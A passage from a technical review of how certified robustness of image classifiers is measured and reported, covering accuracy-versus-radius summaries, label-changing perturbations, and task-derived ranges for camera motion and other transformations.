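The weight on large radii is harder to defend, because a certificate of radius 3.0 is no more useful than one of 2.3 if no plausible attack exceeds 1.0. ACR also has a cut-off, since it averages only up to the certification ceiling. Lowering the cut-off can change which method ranks higher. At σ = 0.5, the method of Sun and colleagues has an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.562 for Gaussian training. But Gaussian training has the higher average CRA over radii from 0 to 0.5, about 57% compared with 55%, based on linear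 interpolation between the published points.

### Full curves, dominance and vote shares

Reporting the full curve requires no choice of weights, and a reader can compute any infimum or average from it. A list of each image's certified radius is better still, because it also allows paired comparisons. For a network trained with CROWN-IBP, Jung and Szyller record the largest of 14 radii at which each image is certified, so the curve can be drawn at those 14 points.

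Comparing full curves does not always identify one classifier as better. One classifier dominates another if its CRA is at least as high at every radius. It then also has at least as high an infimum over any range and at least as high an average under any weighting. Conversely, a classifier whose average is at least as high under every weighting must dominate, because a weighting can put nearly all its weight near a single radius. If neither classifier dominates, each has the higher average under some weighting.

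Dominance is a demanding standard. Sun and colleagues compare seven training methods at three noise scales on CIFAR-10, which makes 63 pairs. At the radii in their table, one method dominates the other in only nine pairs, and just one of those is at σ = 0.5 (CAT-RS over SmoothMix). Dominance alone leaves the other 54 pairs unranked, and some of the nine depend on differences of a few tenths of a point.

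When the number of noisy copies may change, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, which gives the fraction of images whose vote share for the correct class is at least p, for every p from 0.5 to 1. A reader can then estimate CRA for a smaller budget without running the network. Take CAT-RS at σ = 0.5, with 100 copies and α = 0.001:

1. Certifying radius 0.5 requires a lower confidence bound of at least 84% on the vote share. With 100 copies, at least 95 must agree.
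2. The reader looks up the fraction of images with a true vote share of at least 95%.
3. If a paper gives only the CRA curve for 100,000 copies, the reader can use the radius that a 95% share certifies there, about 0.82. CAT-RS has a CRA of 44.6% at 0.75 and 38.5% at 1.0, so the estimate is about 43%, compared with 50.5% for the full budget.

The lookup treats 95% as a sharp threshold, but an image with a true share of 93% still gets 95 or more votes about 29% of the time. Averaging the chance of passing across images gives the exact expected CRA.

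The method works less well for larger budgets. Even when all 100,000 votes agree, the true share might be 99.995% or 100%, and distinguishing the two requires more copies. The distribution also applies to only one σ, since changing the noise changes the votes. Lipschitz networks do not vote, but the distribution of their score margins could be used similarly.

### How recent papers summarize their results

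*Position* (2025) lists the lack of clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes as one of the field's critical gaps. Papers from 2026 still use various summaries.

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki et al., 2026) combines five smoothed networks and reports certified accuracy for each radius and σ, but not ACR. The best variant depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, combining the networks by a geometric median gives 51% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 31% at 0.75, while a weighted vote gives 49% and 36%. The abstract claims superior certified accuracy "on average". Over the four radii with non-zero results, these two variants average 56.5% and 56.0%, so an average would not show that the better choice between them changes with the radius.

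*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict vote shares in one pass instead of sampling 10,000 noisy copies. Its main figure is certified accuracy at radius 0, where an older method of the same kind beats it on CIFAR-10, 72.79% to 70.26%. The paper also reports that 67.58% of images have a vote-share bound between 50% and 75% under the older method, compared with 16.10% under RRISE. At σ = 0.25, a bound of 75% corresponds to a radius of 0.17. The older method's CRA at that radius is therefore at most 32.4%, while RRISE's is at least 54.1%, so the ranking has reversed and RRISE leads by more than 21 points.

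Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify networks that output a number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. A certificate guarantees that the output moves by no more than 10° within the radius. For each method, they pick the one σ with the largest area under the certified accuracy curve, which they compute as the sum over five radii. (They use "ACR" for certified accuracy itself.)

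| Method | σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and gradient | 0.75 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 54% | 5% |
| Mean and variance | 0.06 | 81% | 57% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| α-smoothing (earlier method) | 0.06 | 80% | 65% | 39% | 7% | 0% |

Each row describes a single smoothed model, unlike a table that takes the best σ at each radius. The area serves only to choose σ, and the reader still sees the curve. However, the choice depends on which radii are listed, and stopping at 0.10 might have led to a different σ.

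Li reports CRA for intrusion detection at radii 0.05 and 0.15, together with the median certified radius. The choice of scale does not affect the median, since the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median (for an odd number of inputs). But the median and CRA can move in opposite directions. For one model, increasing σ from 0.5 to 1.0 raises the median from 0.762 to 0.958 and lowers CRA at 0.05 from 79% to 67%.

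*Dual Randomized Smoothing* recommends reporting accuracy at each radius, and does so. On ImageNet, its method beats the best earlier input-dependent method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but trails it by 1.0 point at radius 0 and by 8.2 points at 2.0. The area under the curve from 0 to 2.0 is larger for the new method, so reporting only an average over that range would have hidden both losses.

### What the infimum hides

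The infimum can also miss differences between methods. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Gaussian training and the method of Sun and colleagues have the same infimum, 36.5%, over radii from 0 to 0.5. Gaussian training is better inside that range, with 51.5% at radius 0 compared with 42.0% for the other method. The order reverses beyond the range, and at radius 2.0 Gaussian training scores 6.0% and the other method 20.6%.

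A change in training that raised CRA everywhere except at the edge would leave the infimum unchanged. The infimum also does not measure how quickly CRA falls past the edge. The decline may be slow, or CRA may drop to zero at once if the range ends at the certification ceiling.

Over a range of angles or a two-parameter box, the infimum does not show where the lowest value occurs or how much of the range has values close to it. An infimum of 62% could come from one corner of a box where CRA is 85% nearly everywhere else, or from a classifier that scores 62% throughout. A map of CRA over the box, like those of Korzh and colleagues, distinguishes these cases.

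Accuracy on unperturbed images and CRA at a larger radius recover much of the information missing from CRA at a single radius. With monotone certificates, CRA inside the range lies between the infimum and the accuracy on unperturbed images, which are 36.5% and 51.5% for Gaussian training. Gaussian training has a CRA of 6.0% at radius 2.0, so its CRA between radii 0.5 and 2.0 lies between 6.0% and 36.5%.

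## Choosing a radius or range to suit the task

A paper that reports an infimum needs a reason for the limits of its range. Often the only reason is custom, as with the radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For a given task, the range should include the changes that the system will meet in use, but it must not be so wide that a change within it alters the correct label.

### When a valid certificate guarantees a wrong answer

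A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A valid certificate for a 6 over all rotations from −180° to 180° therefore guarantees that the classifier will read the upside-down image as a 6. CRA counts this as a success because it compares every prediction in the range with the label of the unrotated image.

A test set of upright digits does not expose the error. If it also contained the upside-down image, labelled 9, no classifier could be certified correct on both, since each image lies in the other's range. Without such pairs, CRA over a full circle could in principle reach 100%. The safe range also differs between digits, because a 0 or an 8 looks the same after a half-turn. An evaluator can either use one range narrow enough for the 6 or set a separate range for each class.

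In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem for pixel changes. They examined invariance-based adversarial examples, which change an image's true label but not the classifier's output, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. If ε\*(x) is the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true label, any certificate with a larger radius covers at least one image that the classifier must misclassify.

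A smaller radius excludes changes that alter an image's true class, but it also leaves out harmless changes of the same size. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. Any radius large enough to include the noise therefore also includes the pineapple. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve this problem. But with such a distance and one labelled example per class, anyone could classify every image perfectly by picking the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

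### The human-labelling experiment

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits under an ℓ∞ limit to measure how often the label changes within radii then in use. Their automated method searched for the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One author also edited 50 random test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of its labels were the same new digit.

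| ℓ∞ limit | New label, automated | New label, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), reported the 21%. It also reported 55% for an attack that limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. When that attack succeeded, it altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

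Tramèr and colleagues then tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images it agreed on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Agreement was low because the network kept its original label, as certified, on images that people labelled differently after the change.

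The 87% therefore correctly measures the network's stability, but it is not a lower bound on how often the network is right. If people can alter about 88% of test images within the radius enough to change the correct label, and 87% of test images hold certificates, then at least 75% have both properties. For those images, the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer somewhere in the ball. The estimate rests on 50 images, so it could be off by several points.

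Simple arithmetic would also have given reason to doubt a radius of 0.4, which is close to 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly mid-grey, so every perturbation set contains that grey image. A classifier gives it a single label, and only digits with that label can be certified. CRA at 0.5 therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

A toy model in the same paper shows that a classifier can have high CRA at a radius large enough for perturbations to change the true label. The true label depends only on the sign of one feature, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which is +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world but nearly always matches it in a tidied dataset. The model doesn't specify the match rate, but if it is 95%, for example, a classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 95% at an ℓ∞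 radius of 0.99, even though a change just above 0.5 is enough to alter the true label.

Choosing a small radius does not fully prevent the problem. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained to resist changes below 0.1 still agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data raised agreement, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method had yet improved resistance to label-changing perturbations while preserving resistance to ordinary ones.

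### Label survival at radii in current use

CIFAR-10 research uses much smaller radii, but even these sometimes allow changes that make an image's label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on a network that kept 74% accuracy, then asked a small group of people to label the attacked images it misclassified. They estimate that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score about 90% on this test. Their projections of accuracy for ever-larger networks and datasets also level off at about 90%.

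The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is about 40%, so certified methods are not yet constrained by this limit. Individual certificates may still cover images that people would relabel, since the study did not test certified networks. The 10% might also be higher at the same radius under an attack designed to fool people, because AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the network. The problem is clearer at larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, yet some defenses aimed for robustness at 32/255.

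A transformation can also make an image unrecognizable instead of changing its correct label. Li and colleagues tested their networks on standard sets of corrupted photographs at the highest severity and found that many of the images with altered brightness or contrast were hard even for people to recognize. If the range extends this far, the network must classify images that people could not.

One alternative to the ball is a set of perturbations that depends on where the true label changes. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They define a perturbation's threat as the largest fraction of the distance to a label change that it covers in any unsafe direction. If the label changes after 10 units in one direction, a perturbation of 8 units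 in that direction has a threat of at least 0.8, while one of 8 units at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of 0. Limiting the threat instead of the norm gives sets that can include heavy blur and noise while excluding changes of equal norm that alter the label.

Computing the measure exactly requires knowing the true label of every possible image, as the hardness result suggests. The practical version estimates unsafe directions from training images of other classes. Muthukumar and colleagues evaluate networks under this version with an adapted AutoAttack, so their results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, not certificates.

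Another response is to report where the prediction changes and let the reader judge whether it should. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The method takes a change described in words, such as "triangular", and varies its strength from 0 to 1. For a photograph of a gyoza, a folded dumpling, the prediction stays "gyoza" up to a strength of 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". If the range were fixed at 0 to 1, this would count as a failure, although a sufficiently triangular dumpling may well look like a samosa. However, the certificate covers a path through the model's internal representation, so it does not show at which real shape the prediction changes.

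### From conditions of use to a range

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a camera on a car, these might include the roads, speeds, weather and lighting, and how accurately the camera is mounted. Each condition that affects the image then has to be expressed as a range for a transformation parameter.

Suppose the mount can be off by up to 1° in pitch and the suspension can tilt the camera by up to another 2°, each in either direction. Together they give a pitch range of ±3°. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 3° rotation moves the centre of the view by 1,000 × tan 3°, or about 52 pixels. With half the focal length, the same rotation moves it by about 26 pixels, so a pixel range copied from another paper may correspond to quite different camera errors.

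In the geometry that Durand and colleagues use for flat surfaces, the effect of a camera movement depends on its length divided by the distance to the surface. Moving 10 cm at a distance of 2 m has the same effect as moving 1 m at 20 m, so a range in metres means little unless the paper also states the distance.

The conditions of use also determine which test images to collect. A certificate around one photograph covers only small changes to that photograph, not every road or runway, so the test set has to represent the main kinds of scene and the range has to cover the uncertainty around each.

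An application can also require a range over which labels do not stay correct. A machine that reads digits on loose parcels has to handle them at every angle, but no classifier can always tell an isolated 6 from a 9 when either may be rotated. Certifying a wider range cannot solve this, so the designers have to change the task, for example by turning the parcels upright or underlining the digits.

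### Certified robustness under camera motion

Durand and colleagues tested networks from a verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The table gives the share of images that the network labels correctly with a proof covering the whole range. Roll turns the picture in its own plane, pitch tilts the camera up or down, and yaw turns the camera sideways.

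| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll is the same as the image rotation that most papers on geometric robustness certify, and on these networks it is by far the easiest of the three camera rotations to certify. A certificate for image rotation is therefore a poor substitute where the camera can also pitch or yaw. Durand and colleagues suggest that roll is easier because training may have included similar changes. The zeros for traffic signs are harder to interpret, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases.

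For yaw on MNIST, they also varied the upper end of the range:

| Yaw from 0° to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A paper could report 76%, 25% or 0% for the same network by choosing where to end the range. The ranges also cover only one direction. If a camera can turn either way, CRA over ±5° is at most 25% and could be 0% if different images fail on each side.

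The decline is partly due to the verifier, whose bounds on pixel values are looser over a wide range. Splitting the range into subintervals might recover some certificates at 10° and beyond. The meaning of the angles also depends on an assumed focal length, since handwritten digits have no associated camera. Durand and colleagues chose a focal length that gave reasonable changes of similar size across the datasets.

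Turning a camera brings new scenery into view, but a stored image doesn't include that scenery, so software has to fill the gap. On CIFAR-10, with yaw up to 2.5°, filling the gap with black gave 34% certified accuracy, and grey gave 33%. Repeating the edge pixels or reflecting the image gave 42%, and wrapping the opposite side around gave 35%. At 5°, all five methods gave between 7% and 9%. The choice of padding changed the result by up to 9 points at 2.5°, and differences in padding make papers harder to compare. None of the five methods shows what a real camera would capture. An evaluator could avoid padding by starting from a wider photograph and cropping it after the transformation.

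The most realistic test used a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its developers had trained it without a robustness objective. Only 16% of the test images were certified robust to camera translations of 10 cm, and only 1% to rotations of 1°.

These ranges are tiny for an aircraft. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 10 cm in two milliseconds, and at a height of 100 m, 10 cm is a thousandth of the distance to the ground. Any realistic range of camera angles would contain the 1° range, so CRA over the wider range could be at most 1%. An attack over the same angles would show how many of the uncertified images the classifier actually mislabels.

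### What happens beyond the chosen range

A range derived from conditions of use can be wrong, because a mount may loosen or a lamp may be brighter than expected, so it matters how quickly robustness falls outside the range. Li and colleagues tested classifiers for other transformations beyond the planned range, as they did for translation. In the table, "under attack" is the lowest accuracy under the attacks they tried.

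| Dataset and transformation | Limit | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness | 40% → 50% | 70.0% → 69.6% | 70.4% → 70.0% |
| ImageNet, contrast (with ±40% brightness) | 40% → 50% | 61.4% → 45.0% | 68.4% → 67.6% |
| ImageNet, rotation (with ±20% brightness) | 30° → 45° | 26.8% → 21.8% | 36.8% → 33.4% |
| ImageNet, scaling (with ±30% brightness) | 30% → 50% | 23.4% → 11.6% | 36.0% → 26.6% |
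| CIFAR-10, rotation | 30° → 60° | 63.6% → 37.4% | 69.2% → 46.8% |
| MNIST, rotation | 50° → 60° | 97.4% → 96.6% | 98.2% → 97.8% |

The paper's main text says that certified accuracy for ImageNet brightness drops from 70.4% to 70.0%. According to its tables, those are the accuracies under attack, and the certified accuracies are 70.0% and 69.6%. The mistake does not affect the conclusion for brightness, since the drop is two images out of 500 in both cases.

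Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not degrade suddenly outside the planned range, which holds for brightness and for MNIST but is too generous in general. Certified accuracy for ImageNet scaling halves, and for contrast it falls by 16.4 points when the limit rises by a quarter.

The attack results help explain the losses. For contrast changes, accuracy under attack falls by only 0.8 points, so the attacks found almost no new failures among the inputs that could no longer be certified. For CIFAR-10 rotation, accuracy under attack falls by 22.4 points, nearly as much as certified accuracy, so the classifier fails more often at the larger angles. An engineer unsure of the exact limits should worry more about the rotation result.

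### Reporting a task range beside a standard one

A range set by the task supports a claim about a particular use, but methods are hard to compare if every paper has its own range. Researchers could also exploit the choice, since a slightly different mount or focal length might favour their method. A standard range removes this freedom and makes methods easier to compare, but it may have little to do with any application. Reporting results for both ranges supports the claim and the comparison, if researchers fix the task range before testing and publish the calculation behind it. The standard range needs scrutiny too, because a customary radius such as 0.4 on MNIST can include changes that alter most labels.

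The second figure often takes little extra computation. If a method gives a certified radius for each image, both figures can be calculated from those radii. When one range contains the other, the verifier needs to be run over the narrower range only on images that it could not certify over the wider one.

For the MNIST network of Durand and colleagues, the standard range could be yaw from 0° to 5°. If a camera can turn by at most 3° in that direction, the table would show 25% for the standard range and 57% for the task. If the camera can turn by 10°, the task figure would be 0%, and a buyer would know that the 25% offers no guarantee for that camera.
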